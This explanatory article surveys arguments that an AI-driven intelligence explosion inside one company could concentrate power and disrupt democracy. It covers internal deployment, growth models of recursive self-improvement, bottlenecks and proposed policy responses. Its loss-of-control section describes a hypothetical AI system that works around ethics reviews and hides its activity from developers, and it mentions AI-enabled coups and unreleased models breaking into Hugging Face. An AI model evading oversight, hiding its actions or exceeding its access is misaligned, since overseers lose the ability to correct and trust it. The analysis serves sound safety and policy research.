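# Intelligence explosion, power accumulation and democratic disruption: the arguments and the proposed policy responses

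## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, that would compress years of advances into months or less. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. He noted that designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a machine better than itself.

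In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues tied this idea to democratic politics. They argued that an intelligence explosion could happen inside a single company, that the company's leaders could gather power without anyone outside noticing, and that democratic disruption could follow. Democratic disruption is the sudden or gradual loss of citizens' ability to use elections, law and public institutions to choose and constrain those who govern them. The report came from Apollo Research, which advises governments on the risk of losing control of AI and builds a tool for monitoring AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

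### From training to release

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains and runs the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of work, from writing prose and code to operating a computer. Few such companies exist, partly because entry is expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that money buys compute, the hardware and running time that a company needs to train models, test ideas and run the finished product.

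Bengio and colleagues describe model development as a series of overlapping stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections in its network) whenever the model makes mistakes, until it has learned broad patterns in the data. In post-training, developers refine the model with more specific examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, alternating between this and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then build the model into a usable system with filters, tools and an interface. Deployment follows and can be internal or external.

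The company's staff therefore have access to every model first, and they can start using it before its development is finished. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, quote Anthropic's statement that its model Claude Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

### Inside the company

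Internal deployment is the use of an AI system only inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development by whether the system is already doing useful work. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does privileged work in a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. Their definition therefore includes a publicly sold model that also rewrites its maker's training code, which the usual definition leaves out.

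The in-house version of a model can differ considerably from the public one. Kwon and Casper report that companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, while the public versions are trained to refuse harmful ones. An internal system may also read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. Users complain about a public product, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. None of this happens with an internal system, and regulators have no reliable way of their own to find out that it exists.

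A company may hold a model back because tests and safeguards take time, or because a very large model would cost too much to run for the public. Stix and colleagues expect two other motives to grow. First, researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a model that can do their work may be worth more in the lab than on the market. Second, a company that believes the first to build human-level AI will take the whole market has good reason to keep its best model, and even news of it, from rivals.

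The known gaps run from weeks to more than a year. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it, as Stix and colleagues note, and its speech generator Voice Engine, finished in late 2022, became public only in early 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dates the internal use of an early version to 24 February, and the card was published six weeks later, on 7 April. Between those dates, outsiders learned of the model through an accidental leak, which The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) traced to a misconfigured content system that left nearly 3,000 internal documents publicly accessible. The leaked drafts gave the model's hacking ability as a reason for a slow rollout and said the model was very expensive to run. Even after April, only a small group had access. General users had to wait for Claude Fable 5, which,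 according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, does not respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry.

By November 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and their staff were debating whether to release future frontier models at all. Mills had more than two dozen sources, all anonymous. Some of what the unreleased models have done is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders hear about internal models when the maker announces a success, documents leak, or the models harm someone outside the company, but this tells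 them little about what the systems can do and what the company uses them for.

### From a hidden lead to democratic disruption

Stix and colleagues base their argument on this period, when a model is hidden from outsiders. Suppose a company uses a strong model for AI research. The model helps build a better one, which then helps build one that is better still. If the gains come from software alone, meaning better algorithms, data and code on the chips the company already owns, outsiders would see no new data centre, and tracking chip purchases would not reveal the progress. The company could end up with an enormous AI workforce that works only for its owner.

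Regulators and organised labour might then be unable to restrain the company. Regulators work at human speed and tend to write rules after the event. Organised labour, an older counterweight to corporate power, has little leverage over a company that needs few workers and could train its AI systems not to strike. On this argument, political harm could follow in two ways. Governments could come to depend on a company's systems for critical strategic work, so that whoever controls those systems gradually gains influence without anyone having planned it. Alternatively, a small group could deliberately use the systems to seize the state, which is called an AI-enabled coup.

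All of this is a scenario, and Stix and colleagues hedged nearly every step. They acknowledged having very little information about what companies do internally. The argument has since gained support. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judged from preliminary evidence that a software-driven explosion is possible, and listed a severe erosion of checks on power among its risks. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so the concern is no longer confined to the companies' critics. However, they call the evidence mixed, and the two papers are not fully independent, because Girish Sastry worked on both.

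The Apollo report ends with five recommendations for companies. First, they should extend their frontier safety policies (published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards) to internal use. This includes testing each model for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, before staff use it. Second, they should write usage policies that specify who may use the strongest systems and for what. Third, they should set up a team to run the tests and a separate board to decide whether to allow internal use. Fourth, they should share test results, usage rules and information about capabilities with selected staff and government agencies. Fifth, they should draw up emergency plans with governments.

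The first three mainly target AI that escapes control. Against hidden power in human hands, Stix and colleagues rely chiefly on the fourth, the sharing of information. Its weakness is who does the sharing. In the simplest version of the plan, the company appoints the board that may have to refuse it. Stix and colleagues concede in a footnote that how well such a board works depends on whether others can overrule or disband it, citing what happened to OpenAI's previous board. They also sketch an alternative with government officials as members.

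Stix and colleagues' own survey of other dangerous industries points more towards government regulation. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency even to test an unregistered pesticide. The researchers say they addressed companies because their report was narrow in scope, not because they had judged companies the best place to intervene, and that government measures may be needed later.

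### Six premises

Set out in order, the argument needs the following.

1. AI will automate most AI research. AI systems will do most of the work of designing, training, testing and improving other AI systems.
2. This will greatly speed up progress. AI systems will build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn (recursive self-improvement), and the extra research labour will outrun the growing difficulty of finding improvements.
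3. The gains will at first belong to few people and be hard for others to see.
4. The lead can be turned into power, in the sense of getting one's way against the resistance of others.
5. Existing democratic checks may not hold. Checks on power are the people and institutions able to refuse, expose, reverse or punish what a powerful actor does.
6. Companies' voluntary restraint will not suffice. Promises that no law compels a company to make or keep will not prevent the outcome.

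Stix and colleagues supply the first five, mostly as possibilities. The sixth comes from those who want binding rules. Chan and colleagues partly support it when they ask policymakers to consider mandatory reporting and outside evaluation before internal deployment.

If the argument depends on every premise, it is less likely to hold than any single one of them. For example, if each of the first five premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 17 per cent. That figure is too low for the danger as a whole, because power can also concentrate without an intelligence explosion.

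Stix and colleagues themselves note that early leaders tend to capture a market when the first copy is expensive and the rest are nearly free. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one query costs a few cents. Governments could also grow dependent on a supplier's AI even if progress continued at an ordinary pace. Neither route requires the second premise, and both require only a weak form of the first.

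The second premise is that the leader would pull further ahead of everyone else. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. If a leader moved ten times as fast and the followers stayed four months behind, the gap would equal more than three years of progress at the usual pace. Followers might speed up too, and then the gap would depend on who automated first and by how much.

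The third premise makes two claims, and one can be true without the other. A lead that everybody knows about may still be too large for anyone to counter, though secrecy makes the problem worse by leaving others less time to respond. If the gains spread quickly, no one has much of a lead to exploit, however fast progress is. Chan and colleagues say this kind of diffusion could preserve checks on power.

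The fourth and fifth premises are the ones the political conclusion requires. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory compliance all take time. A company could then be very rich and years ahead in software without being able to impose its will on anyone. And if courts, legislatures, rival firms and the company's own staff could still refuse or block its demands, the company could remain accountable even with a great deal of power.

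The sixth premise concerns the remedy. If it is false, the danger may still be real, but companies can deal with it themselves. The premise gives a reason for new law only if the fourth and fifth premises also have a fair chance of being true.

### Power in human hands and loss of control

Loss of control is a different danger with some of the same causes. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) uses the term for situations where people can no longer govern what an AI system does or its effects. Stix and colleagues illustrate it with a system whose task is to improve AI research. The system runs into ethics reviews and legal delays, learns that working around them brings success, and eventually hides what it is doing from its developers.

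In the other scenario, the AI obeys its users throughout. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and begin to use it for their own ends, perhaps gradually. Corporate abuse usually requires subordinates, who may refuse or tell others, and it leaves written records. With an obedient AI system, the group would avoid most of these risks.

A test for scheming would find nothing wrong in the second case. Making AI follow its operators' intentions would not help either, and might make matters worse, because a usurper could do more with a reliable tool than with an erratic one. Chan and colleagues apply the same reasoning beyond companies, to states and to branches of one government. They also warn that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every developer except a favoured one.

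The two dangers overlap. Stix and colleagues list the AI system itself among those that might carry out a coup, and better outside knowledge of internal systems would help against both dangers. But some precautions reduce one danger while increasing the other. Restricting a powerful model to a few vetted people lowers the risk of theft and careless use, but it also means fewer people can see how the model is used, a drawback that Stix and colleagues acknowledge. Mills found a proposal circulating at the leading companies that has the same problem, which is to keep the strongest models in house permanently. This would keep the models away from criminals and reckless users, but only the companies would have direct use of them.

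## How AI that improves AI could produce an intelligence explosion

AI progress can be very fast without being an explosion. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have meanwhile cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, and improvements after the main training run may be worth another factor of three. Together, these trends improve the best models as much as a 30-fold yearly increase in training compute would. But as long as that factor stays the same, each doubling takes as long as the one before. In an intelligence explosion, AI's own work on AI would make the doublings come faster and faster.

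If AI tools gave a company a one-off speed-up that made its research ten times as fast, it would make a decade of progress every year, but the pace would not rise further. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that even this would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues count a speed-up as a software-driven explosion only if it is what Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

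The term "recursive self-improvement" can cover any of these outcomes, depending on who is using it. Ord applies it whenever AI helps build better AI, even if the gains soon fizzle out. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the full form means systems that build their own successors entirely. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that some writers use the term for any feedback at all and others only for growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and one of the co-authors work at METR, and their paper avoids the term because of this confusion. It also defines "intelligence explosion" more strictly, as capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. The looser definition, years of progress in months, is enough for the political argument, because a company does not need infinite capability to outpace its regulators.

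An example from Stix and colleagues also illustrates the difference between a speed-up and an explosion, though it contains a mathematical slip. They imagined an AI system that triples a company's rate of progress in algorithmic efficiency. They took the current rate as threefold a year and the new one as ninefold, so that a year's progress would take six months. But 9 is 3 squared, so going from threefold to ninefold only doubles the exponential rate. Tripling it gives 3 × 3 × 3, or 27-fold growth a year, and compresses a year's progress into four months, so the slip understates their case. Either figure describes a one-off speed-up, whereas an explosion requires each new system to raise the rate again.

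### From Good's argument to three feedback loops

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, arguing that if each improvement is harder to find than the last, machines can design better machines but the gains can still shrink until progress stalls.

Ray Solomonoff quantified the idea in 1985 with a toy model that Ord recounts. Computers were doubling in speed about every two years. If AI researchers running on those computers took over the work of improving them, each doubling would also double the researchers' speed and so halve the time to the next one. The doublings would take two years, then one, then six months, and after four years speed would be infinite. The roboticist Hans Moravec later refined the model. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, credits David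 Chalmers with the first comprehensive analysis in a respected philosophy journal, which appeared only in 2010. Hutter also distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and this distinction remains a problem for the models.

Solomonoff's loop relied on improving hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves its own software while running on the same chips. In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips, which can run more or better AI. In the full industrial loop, AI and robots also manufacture the chips, so the stock of hardware grows faster. In a related financial loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this financial loop already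 operates within individual AI companies.

In Ord's examples, one round of a loop takes seconds for redesigning the scaffold (the software wrapped around a model), months for finding a better way of pre-training, and decades for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. Chan and colleagues expect software to come first partly because of this difference in speed. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware has to wait for factories and construction. They also argue that AI is getting better at AI research especially quickly, since the work is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the kind of work the companies know best.

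### The growth model

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation to ask whether the software loop would speed up or die away. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labour. The speed at which software improves is then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth the same workforce can achieve.

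With human researchers, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation changes this. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so labour rises in proportion to software quality: E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

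(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines whether progress accelerates. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If they are equal, the growth rate is constant. If β is larger, the growth rate falls, because each improvement adds too little labour to make up for the growing difficulty of the next one. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, so progress accelerates when r exceeds 1.

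Chan and colleagues worked through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI. They started from evidence that software improvements currently double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The table compares this case with one where r is exactly 1 and an invented one where r = 0.7.

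| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r ≈ 1.39) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.70, β = 1.00 (r = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10.3 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 23.8 months |
| Total for nine doublings | 17 months | 40.5 months | 107 months |

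In the accelerating case, progress reaches ten times its starting speed after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months. A year of progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks. In the fading case, nine doublings take almost nine years, and the last one takes two years. AI systems do all the research in both cases, so full automation does not guarantee an explosion.

The 17-month estimate is much less certain than the threshold at r = 1. Most of the acceleration comes late. The 8.5 doublings would take about 38 months at today's pace, so the average pace over the 17 months is little more than twice today's. The estimate also depends heavily on the starting rate. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year for recent models, and starting at threefold would lengthen the 17 months to about 29.

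The tenfold figure also refers to software alone. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes in its simulation *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more compute. If that is right and compute stopped growing, a tenfold increase in the speed of software progress would make AI progress as a whole about five times as fast as before, which is still very fast.

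### An AI workforce of millions

The calculation also leaves out the sudden increase in labour at a company that had just automated all its research, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In a test of AI research skills, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the two figures gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. Frontier AI companies now employ thousands.

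This estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers. Eight hours of work by a model also may not equal eight hours of work by an expert. The estimate is a rough upper range for what the chips could support if AI systems were capable enough. If efficiency keeps improving at the current pace, Chan and colleagues expect the AI workforce to grow 100-fold within months or years of full automation. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

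However, the equation gives absurd results for very large increases in labour, because it sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With λ = 1.40, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress almost 16,000 times faster overnight, but in reality millions of researchers would not make it thousands of times faster. Ho and Whitfill (2025) make the same objection in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, arguing that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a well-known OpenAI researcher, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. They would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries have to come before others. Economists developed the model for whole economies, where inputs and outputs grow by a few per cent a year.

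### How well anyone knows r

The estimates behind the worked example come from Ho and Whitfill, who studied how much AI software had improved for each increase in research effort. They measured improvement using existing estimates of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. They measured effort by counting the papers published in each field, as a stand-in for the number and productivity of its researchers. (Chan and colleagues describe this as a count of unique authors.) They used Bayesian statistics to find the values of λ and β that best fitted the two series.

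The central estimates of r for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which favours acceleration in all of them. The highest is for language models, where the 90 per cent interval, from 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so the evidence there is also compatible with progress that fades.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research labour. Ideas cross between fields, and the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a type of connection that owes much to work in computer vision. A count of language papers misses that labour, while a count of all AI papers includes much work that never helped language models. The true r is higher than the estimate if the missing labour grew more slowly than the counted labour, and lower if it grew faster.

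Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year, compute at 1.3 and software efficiency at 1.1. They assume that compute makes up two thirds of the research input, which puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. They add that extra labour contributes much less if experiments need compute and the stock of chips stays fixed. Under one simple assumption about how labour and compute combine, all their estimates of r fall by two thirds, to below 1. Whether chips limit research that much is disputed.

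Another problem is that the software gains took place while companies were using more and more compute, and some, such as the Transformer, help a lot in big training runs but relatively little in small ones. An estimate that credits all of this gain to research will therefore be too high if compute stops growing. This seems the most serious doubt about r, because a software-driven explosion would by definition happen on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and nobody has data from such a period.

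Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out the large improvements made after pre-training. They also treat better AI as equivalent to more AI, though a million mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Ord remarks that a model in which A measures efficiency describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter. Ho and Whitfill accept the problem but not that correcting it must raise r. If research output is measured as intelligence instead of efficiency, it may have grown much more slowly.

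The value of λ is also odd. Ord notes that in the standard model λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. An average of 1.40 would mean that they help each other so much that doubling their number makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The ratio r could be about right even if both exponents are too large, but the timetable depends on the difference between them. With λ = 1 and r still at 1.39, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. On this evidence, r is more likely above 1 than below it, but the evidence is too weak to plan around a date.

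### The time each round takes

In Solomonoff's model and in the first column of the table, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In the worked example, that date is about 19 months after the start and only two months after progress becomes ten times as fast. Ord calls this singular growth. Hardly anyone expects it to happen literally, since physical limits would intervene, but the idea shapes how people imagine the run-up.

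Ord's main objection is that the equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas a company has to finish an improvement before the improved system can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the "generation time". If it can never fall below some minimum, however short, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite no matter how large the gains become.

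Singular growth therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Generations lasting 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take one year in total. If they instead last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and capability never reaches infinity. When generation times shrink fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters, as long as the total gain grows without limit.

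Without this, growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if each round adds the square of the current capability, growth overtakes every exponential even when the generation time never changes. Earlier models mostly leave out growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, because they share the form dA/dt = kA^r, in which all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. (Ord's r is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. It crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β but is otherwise a different number.) Ord considers faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity the default once rounds take time.

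In the worked example, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, but Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. To keep to the example's timetable, a company would have to shorten its rounds drastically, improve existing models without retraining them, or get several doublings out of each new generation. Some shortening is plausible. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so each round could take less time than the last.

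Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can get arbitrarily close to zero, and he sketches an explosion in phases. In the first, progress is exponential at human speed. In the second, AI takes over more of the research, so generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. In the third, once generations can get no shorter, growth settles into a much steeper exponential at machine speed, until the room for improvement runs out and progress levels off. Outsiders would still have reason to worry, because the second and third phases could contain decades' worth of progress at the old pace.

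It also makes an explosion harder to recognise in advance. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but never become singular, even though the early figures look like the start of a run to infinity. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. An r above 1 over a few years is only modest evidence of singular growth. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier AI companies to report their generation times, which have so far had little attention.

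### Acceleration before full automation

The condition r > 1 applies only when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues have a version that also applies while people still do part of it. It multiplies three quantities: the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency when research effort rises by 1 per cent, in research effort when AI capability rises by 1 per cent, and in AI capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the product is greater than 1, the loop accelerates by itself. The first quantity is r. Chan and colleagues' model is the special case in which the other two multiply to 1, because research labour rises in step with software quality.

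Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimated its response to algorithmic efficiency at about 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

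The best available figure falls short of this. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above that model. In a later survey, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated. A rate of 15 per cent a point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

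The safety margin is small because the threshold falls as r rises. With Chan and colleagues' average of 1.39, the same formula gives a threshold of about 11 per cent instead of 15. With 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, it gives about 8 per cent, which is below the reported 9. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The figures support, at most, the conclusion that the loop had probably not become self-sustaining by mid-2026 and was getting stronger.

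Cunningham and colleagues' more lasting contribution may be to ask which capabilities would accelerate. The loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms, so the broad capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy could lag behind. AI might advance very quickly in programming, mathematics and other work where a computer can check the answer, while improving only slowly at messier tasks.

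Even the narrow acceleration could be brief. Suppose training involves two processes that each use compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Once that process needs very little compute, the other accounts for almost all of the total, and improving the first further saves little. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

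However, Cunningham and colleagues think some discoveries could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. For example, a system built to do well on benchmarks might find a way for models to learn from far less data and to keep learning while in use.

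## What could stop or slow an intelligence explosion

Even if r is above 1, progress accelerates only as long as research labour is what limits it. A company with millions of AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments, training data and time for each training run. Until automation was complete, it would also need people for the work AI could not do. Any of these could become a bottleneck, an input so scarce that adding more of the others hardly helps.

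### Compute for experiments

Testing an idea for a better model usually means training something. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold on the same chips, each would have a thousandth of the compute. How much this would slow progress depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, because researchers can discard weak ideas early and design smaller tests. If they are complements, extra researchers add little without extra chips.

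The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to staff when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Compute and staff are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In Whitfill and Wu's model (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025), a software-driven explosion needs only r > 1 if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. In that case human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

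They estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They assumed that a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do, so its response to changing prices shows how easily one can replace the other. Their baseline version counts raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee.

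The other version counts only experiments close in size to the largest current models. If those models become ten times larger, the same chips can run only a tenth as many of these experiments. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

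The two versions support opposite conclusions from the same shift in spending from wages to compute. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if compute can replace staff. The other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies therefore spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

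Neither estimate deserves much weight. If the baseline were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but doing so reversed it. The baseline also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold of 1 rather than above it, though too close to 1 to tell the difference.

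The experiments version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. The level of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but no public figures show whether it did.

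The usual reply is that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and Chan and colleagues point out that this already works from very small scales. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, extrapolation would remove the bottleneck only if AI researchers kept getting better at it. If their skill is fixed and a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests, but the number is still limited. More efficient algorithms do not help either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training in the same proportion.

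Scarce compute would not stop progress, since companies keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Progress that depended on this growth could still be fast, but outsiders could follow much of it by tracking chip purchases, so a hidden lead would be less likely.

### Data

Models have learned mostly from internet text and expert-written examples. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly worked around these limits by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the successful ones, but this requires a quick and reliable way to check the answers.

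The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that an AI agent doing AI research can often change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, compared the datasets and model designs of 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. This could slow an explosion if improving the data required experts in other fields, but the gains came mainly from better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without such expertise. An AI system able to do their job could presumably make these improvements too.

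One critic argues that most of the work is defining a measure that models cannot game. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These would help a company notice a better learning algorithm, but they would not provide data that nobody has collected. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology, for example, to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive real-world feedback. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to make an explosion uneven across subjects than to prevent one in AI research.

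### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes ten days, and AI can do nine days' worth of the work 20 times faster. Those nine days shrink to 0.45, but the tenth still takes a full day. The project now takes 1.45 days, so it is about 6.9 times faster, and people's work fills more than two thirds of the time. The general formula is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design and which Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to science. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, then

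overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

However large S becomes, the result can never exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 10 in this example.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI 20 times faster | AI 200 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 66.9 | 100 |

While people still do a tenth of the work, making AI ten times faster at the tasks it already does speeds up the work as a whole only a little. Extending AI to most of the remaining tasks helps much more. If people always had to do that tenth, the work could never go more than ten times faster than it would without AI. That limit would rule out runaway acceleration, but an AI company could still get far ahead of its regulators.

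The formula also assumes a fixed division of work between people and AI, which Duraisamy acknowledges is a simplification. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats the strength of bottlenecks as a third quantity, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them. That share changes as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as making AI researchers cheaper to run and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. If each doubling of software quality halved the human share, it would double the ceiling in the table, from 10 to 20 to 40. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how fast the human share shrinks.

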